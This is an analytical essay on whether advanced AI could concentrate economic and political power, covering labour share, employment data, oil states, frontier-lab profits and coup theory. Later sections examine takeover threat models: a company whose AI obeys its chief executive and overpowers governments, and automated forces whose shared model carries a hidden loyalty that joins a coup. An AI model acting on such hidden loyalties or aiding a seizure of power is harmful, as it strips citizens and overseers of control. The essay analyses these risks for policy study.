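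Wages can also fall. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI separately from other physical capital. In the model, more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise while labour's share falls.

### The debate over which case applies

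The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich would own an ever larger share of the economy unless wars or taxes intervened. His model requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to be above 1. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty's claim will probably hold in the future, although it was wrong about the past.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour limits production. Extra machines are of little use without workers to operate them. But if robots and AI systems can do every job, extra machines no longer need extra workers, and Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to the owners of machines.

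Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income but disputes the inference that the share will reach 100%. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus compensation for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. Rapid progress increases depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. An owner whose chips lose 30% of their value each year has to earn about 34% a year to keep buying them. Accumulation might therefore stop with capital's share at 60% or 70%.

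This objection matters for politics because workers could keep a great deal of leverage even after their share of income falls. In the CES example with σ at 2, a general strike would still destroy about half of output when workers receive 30% of income.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models work as tasks ranked by complexity, instead of using a single elasticity, and assumes that simpler tasks are automated first. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse when automation reaches it, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation.

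Past estimates of the elasticity σ can't settle this debate, because they describe machines that could do only a few of the things people do. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) questions whether σ is stable at all. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that models of production also tend to leave out what customers want. If patients insist on a human nurse, nurses' labour keeps its value even when a robot could do the work.

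### What has happened to jobs

The best-known American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks.

The study found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

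Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15% by the same measure. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

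Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The evidence for that explanation is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate their work, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks when the analysis accounts for education. Education might be a rival explanation, or it might be the way AI reduces employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

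The sample has few small firms, and the main analysis excludes new ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from a technology appear before job creation, using census data since 1978 to compare established firms with later entrants. If AI follows that pattern, a panel of established firms will show the losses first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they acknowledge that ADP's clients may not fully represent new businesses.

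Firms that spend heavily on AI appear to be hiring. The economist Anders Humlum, in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs. At the largest investors in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. But this may be because fast-growing firms buy more AI. Adopters may also take customers from rivals, so they could hire while the industry as a whole shrank.

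*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures graduates' exposure to AI by their college major, based on the jobs that earlier graduates with that major took. This measure includes people who never found a job, whom studies that classify people by their current job miss. A student who chose accounting before ChatGPT was released counts as exposed even if she ends up working in a café.

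Even if AI caused the whole gap, its effect on workers' leverage would be mixed. People who are not hired have no labour to withhold. But if firms train fewer juniors, they will depend more on their experienced staff, at least until AI can replace them too.

### What has happened to the labour share

The US labour share, the portion of output that goes to workers, fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab puts the share for nonfarm businesses at 65% in the early 1950s. Over the past year, hourly pay grew by 1.0% after inflation, more slowly than output per hour, which grew by 2.1%.

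US workers' share of GDP began falling decades ago, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) names weaker unions and the movement of manufacturing abroad among the main causes. It also reported a share of 52.9% for the second quarter. That figure must have been revised up, because the later release called 53.0% a record low, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little.

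*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's caution that much of the rise in capital's share comes from housing and from firms charging more above cost, so some of it may have nothing to do with machines. The labour share also includes chief executives' salaries, which means it could stay at 53% while most employees lost leverage and a few gained it.

### Democracy as a concession

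*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, sets out the main theory connecting economic and political power. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extend the vote when ordinary people can threaten to disrupt the economy or overthrow the elites, and when the elites would lose more by repressing people than by giving way.

Elites could offer people payments instead of the vote, but people can't trust promises of future payments because they may lose the ability to organise. Suppose workers can revolt this year but probably not in the next nine. A revolt would be worth 35 units to them after subtracting the damage it would cause. The elite offers 20 now, which is too little, and workers don't believe its promise of more later. With the vote, workers could tax the elite 5 units a year, or 50 over the decade, so they accept the vote and don't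 revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson also ask when democracies survive. An elite may stage a coup if it would save more in taxes than the coup costs. In the CES example with σ at 2, owners would lose 60% of their income during a general strike at the start, but only 13% after capital per worker had risen a hundredfold. If a democracy taxes their income at 30%, a year-long strike against a coup would cost them two years of tax savings at the start but only about five months' worth after capital had grown, so the threat of a strike would deter them much less.

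The value of labour has never been enough to secure political rights. In the early 1950s, American workers received 65% of output, yet southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting. Their labour was valuable, but violence and the law made it dangerous for them to organise.

Other theories give workers a smaller role. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that newly rich groups pushed for representation because they feared the state would seize their property. If they are right, the owners of AI companies might want courts and legislatures that restrain the government, though not necessarily a vote for everyone.

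Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They argue that "real power" can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy, and that the ability to destroy may remain widely distributed. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. Such threats seem a poor substitute for strikes. A strike works only if many people join it, so it tends to serve demands that many people share, whereas one person with a virus can demand money for himself. A government would also have a strong reason to watch everybody who might make such a threat.

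### Does oil hinder democracy?

States funded mainly by oil are the closest existing case of governments that don't need their citizens' labour. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of farm products and other commodities did not.

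Ross found tentative support for three explanations, all of which could also apply to AI. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces the demand for representation. They can also pay for larger security forces, and their countries can grow rich without the education and specialised work that helped people to organise elsewhere.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparisons between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between them. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it found oil. Using data going back to 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such effect, and in many versions of the analysis, greater reliance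 on resources was associated with slightly more democracy.

The two methods can disagree. In a hypothetical case, one country scores 2 on a ten-point scale of democracy both before and after it finds oil, while its neighbour, which has no oil, rises from 3 to 8 over the same period. Comparing the two countries at the end gives a gap of 6 points, which suggests that oil does great harm to democracy, but the oil country's own history suggests that it does none. Both methods could mislead, because the oil country might have democratised along with its neighbour if it had not found oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region.

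Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time series hides a change in the 1970s. Until that decade, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and allowed oil's effect to differ before and after this change, they found that oil harmed democracy in the later period.

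Averaging over a long period can easily hide such an effect. If oil makes no difference for 70 years and then lowers a country's score by 3 points for 30 years, the average effect over the century is only 0.9 points. But researchers who are free to choose where to split the data can sometimes find an effect by chance. Andersen and Ross had a good reason to choose the 1970s, since the nationalisations are documented and changed exactly what should matter under the theory. Their reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether the effect was constant. It is less convincing as proof that oil causes autocracy, because dropping the earlier data leaves only a few decades, which include the end of the Cold War.

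### Where AI differs from oil

If Andersen and Ross are right, the political effect of AI profits depends on who collects them. Profits that stay with AI companies would resemble oil income before the 1970s, which did little to strengthen local rulers, although foreign companies had a great deal of leverage over those rulers. Taxing those profits could move a country closer to the oil states of the 1980s, and so to the rentier state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

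Governments may also find AI harder to tax than oil, because an oil field can't leave the country. Trammell and Patel consider two countries that start with the same amount of capital. One raises its taxes, and investors send all new investment to the other. The low-tax country then has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, and within a year if it is 100%. A government in that position would depend on the owners of AI rather than on its voters. Albrecht adds that as long as labour matters, taxing capital also hurts workers, because less investment means lower wages.

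Wide ownership of AI companies would weaken the comparison with oil. If most citizens lived on income from shares in these companies, the government would still have to tax millions of people. Stock ownership is far from that wide today. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. Small shareholders also rarely control a company, so wide ownership could protect people's incomes without giving them any say over what AI systems do.

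Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remains one. Ross's result combines autocracies that never democratised with democracies that broke down, and only the breakdowns are relevant to the United States or the European Union, which are already democratic. The oil states are a closer comparison for China, because AI revenue could remove one of the pressures on its government to share power.

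Advanced AI is more worrying than oil wealth because it could leave people with nobody who needs their work. An oil state can ignore its citizens' labour, but other employers still want it. Rulers might still need soldiers and officials. Whether conscription helped people win the vote is a separate dispute.

### Observations that would settle the question

Researchers can estimate σ for AI before full automation by measuring how firms' spending changes when AI gets cheaper. Suppose a call centre spends $40 on AI for every $60 it spends on staff, and the price of AI halves. If σ is 2, it will then spend $80 on AI for every $60 on staff. If σ is 0.5, it will spend about $28 on AI for every $60 on staff. Repeating the estimate every year would show whether σ is rising as AI takes on more tasks, which would support Trammell and Patel's argument. If σ stayed below 1 in the industries that use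 AI most, that would be strong evidence against it.

If AI is behind the fall in the labour share, it should fall fastest in those industries, after accounting for housing and higher mark-ups. The employment gap should also spread to workers in their thirties and forties, without new firms making up the loss.

Strikes would be a more direct measure of leverage. Researchers could compare how much output a firm loses per day of strike, and how much the strikers win, before and after the firm adopts AI. If the losses shrink and settlements get worse while wages elsewhere are still rising, workers are losing leverage before the loss shows up in their pay.

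Testing the political half of the argument requires cases in which people lost economic leverage but kept their votes. The American districts that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports after 2000 may be one such case. Researchers could measure how often Congress voted the way residents wanted before and after the losses, and compare the change with that in similar districts that kept their factories. If representatives paid less attention to the districts that lost jobs, that would support the argument. But if both parties competed harder for votes there, that would suggest an established democracy can protect people whose work has lost value.

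Countries where a few AI or data-centre companies come to pay most of the taxes would be a much closer test of the theory. Researchers could use V-Dem's scores to check whether elections and courts weakened there compared with similar countries that still taxed wages. If the labour share fell below, say, 30% for two decades in a few democracies, and voters there continued to remove governments and tax the owners of capital, that would be good evidence that people can keep political power after their labour loses its value.

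## Whether a lead in AI lasts and who gains from it

If AI moves income from workers to owners, it matters which owners receive it and how secure their position is. A leading developer might stay ahead of its rivals, profit from its lead, and dictate terms to customers and governments, but none of these guarantees the others. A developer could have the best model every year and earn very little if rivals a few weeks behind keep prices low, and a highly profitable developer could still have to obey a regulator.

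### How often the leader changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models held the lead in turn, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

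These figures make the lead look less stable than it is. Epoch counts a change of leader whenever a model's estimated score exceeds the previous highest, even if the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. In another edition of Epoch's scores, GPT-5.5 Pro leads 161.3 to 161.0.

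Epoch also counts a change in the lead when a company overtakes its own model, as OpenAI did when o3-pro replaced o3. The leading company changes less often than the leading model. Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead since June 2024, so OpenAI and Google had held the lead between them for most of two years. How long each company leads matters more for research on power than how long each model does.

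### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a good measure of how fast others catch up, because anyone can get access to one once it is published. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model has to beat the earlier leader's score outright.

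Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model on its release day with earlier closed models. A Japanese article from HeadTopics, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), reports his results up to 3 December.

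| Test | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| Fixed index, on each open model's release date | 2 to 6 months | HeadTopics |

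The lag is probably longer on private questions because developers of open models tune them to the public questions. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and faulty hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

Raschka's method measures open models on the day they are released, when they compare best with closed models. On its release day, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude that was 64 days old. By 3 December that version of Claude was 93 days old, and its successor scored 368 points to Kimi's 337.

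The studies also disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind are open models?* finds that their lag has grown since January 2025, while the AI Security Institute finds that it was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk. The lag may have grown for some skills and shrunk for others, so a claim that open models are catching up needs to specify the skill.

### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

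A lag in months measures how long a follower takes to reach the leader's present level. It doesn't measure how much better the leader is. If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is m months ahead is

2^(m/d)

times as capable as the follower. With a lead of four months and a doubling time of four months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability starts to double every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable. A chart of the lag would show a flat line at four months throughout.

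Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, with no acceleration so far. In early 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at that rate. However, a point on the index has no fixed practical meaning, so the practical difference between models 8 points apart could grow even while the index rises steadily.

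Figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, suggest that the gap between open and closed AI models is shrinking, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla measured capability by the length of task that a model completes half the time, and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in September 2026. It also estimated that capability doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. By those figures, closed models are about 1.7 times as capable, and open models would catch up in roughly 11 months if both trends continued. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

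Even an open model that matched the leader would be hard for most people to use. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, which is a larger gap than the one the 4.4-month figure is based on.

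Followers' progress may also depend on the leader. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese developers train their systems on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. If distillation explains much of their speed, a leader could slow its rivals by keeping its best model for internal use. Outsiders would then underestimate its lead, because Epoch can score only models with enough public results.

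### Who keeps the profits

Anthropic filed a public prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. It is a much better source than leaked revenue figures, because a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives these results:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
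| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

The company also reported a loss before tax of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), most of this was a $72.4 billion accounting charge that arose because Anthropic's value had risen, not money spent on the business. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an operating margin of 11%, though the margin is less certain because it is an "adjusted" figure that he got through Bloomberg.

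Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to other companies. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure took 55% of it, down from 201% a year earlier. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If both years' rates applied to a $100 sale through one of these partners, the partner would keep roughly $16, computing would cost $55, and Anthropic would have $29 left for everything else.

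Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, supply much of its compute and sell competing models. Sharma (2026) reports in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. These companies can therefore gain from Anthropic's success even when its model beats theirs. Sharma argues that such ties make the market look more competitive than it is.

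Further up the supply chain, Nvidia and TSMC probably face much less competition than the developers who need their products. Nvidia's 83% share alone adds 6,889 points (83²) to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, nearly four times the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Stead and Hobbs took this share, and the large shares they report for TSMC and three cloud companies, from other sources. The shares also can't be compared directly, because Nvidia's covers sales in one quarter while the cloud companies' covers machines from many years.

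### Will high profits last?

The most obvious barrier to new competitors is the cost of training. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* points out that a student could start Facebook in a college dormitory, but only the best-financed companies can train a frontier model.

Epoch AI also argues that the largest developer would get more from every chip than its smaller rivals do. A developer that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies of its model and can also train a better one. If the better model makes each copy 20% more productive, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Epoch notes that prices may fall as output rises, which would reduce the gain.

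Demand may also favour the leader. In a Noahpinion post, Noah Smith argues that defenders against hacking need a model as good as the attackers'. If so, the best developers could charge high prices for years. Smith acknowledges that followers might catch up and drive down margins if progress slowed.

However, many of Anthropic's customers could cancel at any time, and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. So far, increased spending by the customers who stayed has far outweighed the loss of those who left. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September, even after subtracting those who left.

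Cheap rivals are gaining users faster than revenue. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, models from the top American and Chinese developers were used about equally in May 2026. Over the next month, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure that Tom's Hardware cites. The usage and revenue figures cover different periods, but customers seem willing to pay a large premium for difficult work.

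A developer can also lose its independence while its technology succeeds. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a *New York Times* estimate that Anthropic's contracts for compute and other infrastructure could total $807 billion. Some of these contracts have conditions or allow early cancellation, but Anthropic must pay for the rest whether or not it uses the compute. Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* describes a scenario in which competition slows Anthropic's revenue so much that these commitments force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. Users would still have cheap AI, but there would be one fewer independent developer.

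### What a crash might do

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns of a similar scenario. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings, 2026), he argues that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines ahead of demand, and most went bust after the panic of 1873, according to Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026).

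The argument depends on the largest companies having other income. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can survive years of losses on AI, as the AI Now Institute also argues. A developer that sells nothing else may run out of money, and the larger companies could then buy its staff, models and data centres cheaply. Anthropic is better protected than most such developers, with about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June 2026.

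A crash could also hurt the giants. Their stakes in developers would lose value, and their cloud businesses would lose some of their largest customers. Sharma expects the cross-holdings to spread one firm's failure to the others. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China might gain from a crash. Its forecast of a crash rested partly on the view that language models had reached a plateau, but the best score on Epoch's index rose from about 155 in December 2025 to 161 in April 2026. Its argument about China could still hold if disappointing revenue caused a crash.

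The likelihood of a crash is also disputed. In an April interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali compares J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion in investment by 2030 with annual AI revenue of tens of billions. Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though this is still small beside $5 trillion. By late November, chip stocks were roughly 40% below their June peak and Anthropic's shares had fallen below their listing price. A crash in Wheeler's sense would require developers to fail or sell themselves, so the fall in share prices is not yet a crash. If one happens, regulators could test Wheeler's prediction by recording who buys the developers' data centres and how prices change afterwards.

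### Could a company overpower a government?

A company might be able to dictate terms to a state if its lead became large enough. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, sets out how this could happen:

1. As AI makes hacking, fraud and weapons more dangerous, people will need AI to protect themselves from AI.
2. The leading companies are only a few months apart today. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will come to mean a much larger gap in capability.
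3. The leader's AI could become so powerful that neither human institutions nor rival AI systems could defend against it.
4. Police and armed forces would then have to rely on the leader's own AI. Or the company could keep that AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.
5. A company whose AI obeyed its chief executive, or that had such weapons, could therefore threaten even the US government.

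Premise 1 already holds for software security, where developers use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Premise 2 is a conditional forecast. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself, which shows that a leading company wants this but not that it will work. The steady rise in Epoch's index is some evidence that such self-improvement had not happened by mid-2026.

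Premise 3 is the most demanding. The leader's AI would have to be better than all its rivals' systems combined, even where defenders have an advantage, such as access to their own networks. The leader would also need chips, electricity and buildings that others control. For example, Anthropic rents compute from Amazon and Google, and a government could order them to switch it off. The government would lose that leverage only if the company became able to resist by force or if the government could no longer function without the company's AI.

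Linch, commenting on Cotra's post, thinks it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise AI companies, with the executive branch deciding which models they release and what those models aim for. The post by nonplus puts routes led by company leaders at only about 8%, for a similar reason. Governments have already shown some willingness to intervene. The Department of War excluded Anthropic within weeks of their dispute becoming serious, and Mint describes the US government as controlling access to the most advanced models, though unpredictably.

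A government has to notice the lead and act before it grows too large. The Department of War gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. If capability doubled every month, a company's AI would become 64 times as capable in those six months. The lead might also be harder to notice if the company didn't release its best model. Shareholders might not be able to stop the company either. Zvi expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special share, even though the company is now public.

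Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An independent party would check that they complied. She prefers these rules to keeping several companies equally capable, because a closer race would leave less time to make AI safe.

The rule on sales would make a hidden lead much harder to maintain, but a company could set a price that nobody else would pay. Unless it allowed a delay, the rule would also have forbidden Anthropic from using Mythos to find security flaws before releasing it widely. Training models to obey the law would protect the public from the company but not from a government that could change the law. If Linch is right about nationalisation, that is the larger gap in her proposal.

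### The size of organisations

AI might also concentrate power by increasing the size an organisation can usefully reach. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, notes that large firms have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, yet stop growing at some point. He thinks they stop because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own aims, hide information from one another and need supervision.

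Suppose each worker adds $100 a day to a firm's output and each pair of workers costs 10 cents a day to coordinate. Ten workers make 45 pairs, but 1,000 make 499,500. The firm does best with about 1,000 workers, because each additional worker would cost more to coordinate than they add in output. If coordination costs fell by 99%, the best size would be about 100,000 workers.

Dai expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, to remove almost all of these costs. If every worker were an AI system whose only goals were the chief executive's, nobody would need to monitor or bargain with anybody. He thinks some countries might therefore put all their productive resources under a single AGI, perhaps one that obeys a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refuse.

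In a comment on her own post, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar doubts that the economies of scale would be so large. An economy run by copies of one system might be less inventive than one with many specialised systems, and a single flaw could affect every part of it. She adds that even if Dai is right, his mechanism leads to extreme concentration only if there is also a large gap in capability. If many countries have similar AI, each can reorganise in the same way and none has a reason to dominate the others.

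Dai's answer is convincing for power between countries, but less so for power inside them. If ten countries have equally good AI and each country's leader controls its economy, no country would dominate the others, but ten people would control ten economies. Competition between the countries could push them towards this arrangement. So Dai's mechanism could concentrate power over citizens without any country gaining a lead in AI.

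AI might also make it cheaper for firms to deal with one another, for example by writing contracts and checking that suppliers keep to them. Firms would then have less reason to merge. Researchers could compare AI's effect on costs inside large firms with its effect on the cost of buying from outsiders. If it mainly cuts the cost of buying from outsiders, firms should outsource more work and stay smaller, contrary to Dai's prediction.

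## Whether rulers will still need other people's cooperation

Like workers, other people a ruler relies on can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, police officers can let protesters go, and officials can delay an order until it no longer matters. The argument about AI-enabled coups depends on machines doing these people's jobs and not refusing. Political scientists have long studied whose refusal matters and why. Their work suggests that a ruler with automated forces would need fewer people, but those few could have a lot of power over him.

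### The supporters a leader has to keep

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out *selectorate theory*. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a presidential democracy the coalition is roughly half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

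The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. Suppose he has $500 million, enough to build a clean water system worth $1,000 to each person in the country. If he needs a million supporters, he could pay them only $500 each, so they would prefer the water. If he needs 10,000, he could pay them $50,000 each, and they would prefer the cash. If AI replaced most soldiers and officials, the coalition might shrink, and the theory predicts that the ruler would then spend less on things everyone uses. This could happen even if he still needed the public's labour and taxes.

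The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal. Someone who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. In a simple version of the theory, the chance of getting a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 100 supporters and could draw them from 100,000 people, a defector's chance is 0.1%, so a modest reward keeps supporters loyal.

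Automation could also shrink the selectorate, the pool of people from which a ruler draws his essential supporters. Suppose only ten people can operate the automated forces and the ruler needs five of them. A defector's chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition rises to 50%, and each of the five can demand a great deal. Such a ruler might be less secure than an ordinary dictator, unless AI could replace those ten people too. Even then, he would depend on whoever supplied his chips and electricity.

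The evidence for the theory is mixed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the original tests in 2008, controlling properly for democracy, and found that many of the results did not hold up. Coalitions are also hard to observe, and the usual index infers their size from features such as whether the military runs the government. The index would probably not change if a ruler replaced his officials with software but kept the same constitution.

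### Why soldiers join a coup

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains how coups succeed or fail once they begin by treating them as a *coordination game*, in which a player's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Each commander tries to end up on the side that the others will choose. Singh argues that a coup differs from a battle because most soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, and from an election because officers often back a side they dislike.

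The outcome of a coup can depend more on what people expect to happen than on who has the weapons. The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose an army has ten battalions, and each commander will join a coup only if he expects at least five others to join. If the plotters already control three automated battalions, which would not hesitate in this way, he needs to expect only two more. Partial automation could therefore make a coup more likely to succeed long before machines could replace a whole army. But if the automated battalions obey the elected government, or refuse illegal orders from anyone, plotters have to win over more of the remaining commanders.

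The people who are left would still have to guess, and AI could make their guesses worse. A fake video of a general surrendering might persuade some officers that the coup had won. But once officers know how easy such videos are to make, they will also be slower to believe a real one. That would hinder both plotters who want to look victorious and governments that want to rally loyal troops. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

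Singh also found that coup attempts by generals succeed more often than those by lower ranks, which fits his theory because a general can influence what many other officers expect. In an automated force, a technician who controls the software might have similar influence without a high rank. Rules about who may give orders would therefore have to cover technicians as well as officers.

### Armed forces that check one another

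In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria tried to protect themselves from their own armies. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched one another.

AI could make the first of these practices less important, because a ruler would not need a cousin to command a unit that follows instructions automatically, but he would need to trust the people who train and update its software. The other two practices work only if the forces are independent. Suppose each of two forces has a 10% chance of joining a coup. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both join is 1%. If both run on the same AI model and would join only because of a hidden loyalty in it, the chance that both join is 10%, and the second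 force adds no protection.

Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) tests whether such counterweights to the army work, using data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where a ruler has them. But she did not find that they deter attempts. Creating a new counterweight makes an attempt more likely in the following year, because regular officers resent losing money and status to a rival.

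An AI-run guard would be a new counterweight of this kind. The officers it was about to replace would resent it and might attempt a coup while they still could. If De Bruin's finding also applies to AI-run guards, the risk of a coup could rise during the transition to automated forces, even if those forces made coups harder afterwards.

Established democracies rely less on rival armies. Their officers learn that they must obey the law, and they expect their colleagues to refuse illegal orders, which makes it safer for them to refuse too. AI systems would not have these habits unless developers trained them to and someone outside the chain of command could check the result.

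### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers who need large numbers of soldiers may have to offer something in return. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that elites extended the vote to give ordinary men a reason to fight. This fits Sweden, where campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". The country introduced general conscription in 1901 and passed a law giving most men the vote in 1909. It also fits the United States, which lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

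Other cases don't fit. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1814, but until 1918 it gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Russia began drafting men from all classes in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Black Americans served in both world wars while southern states kept most of them from voting.

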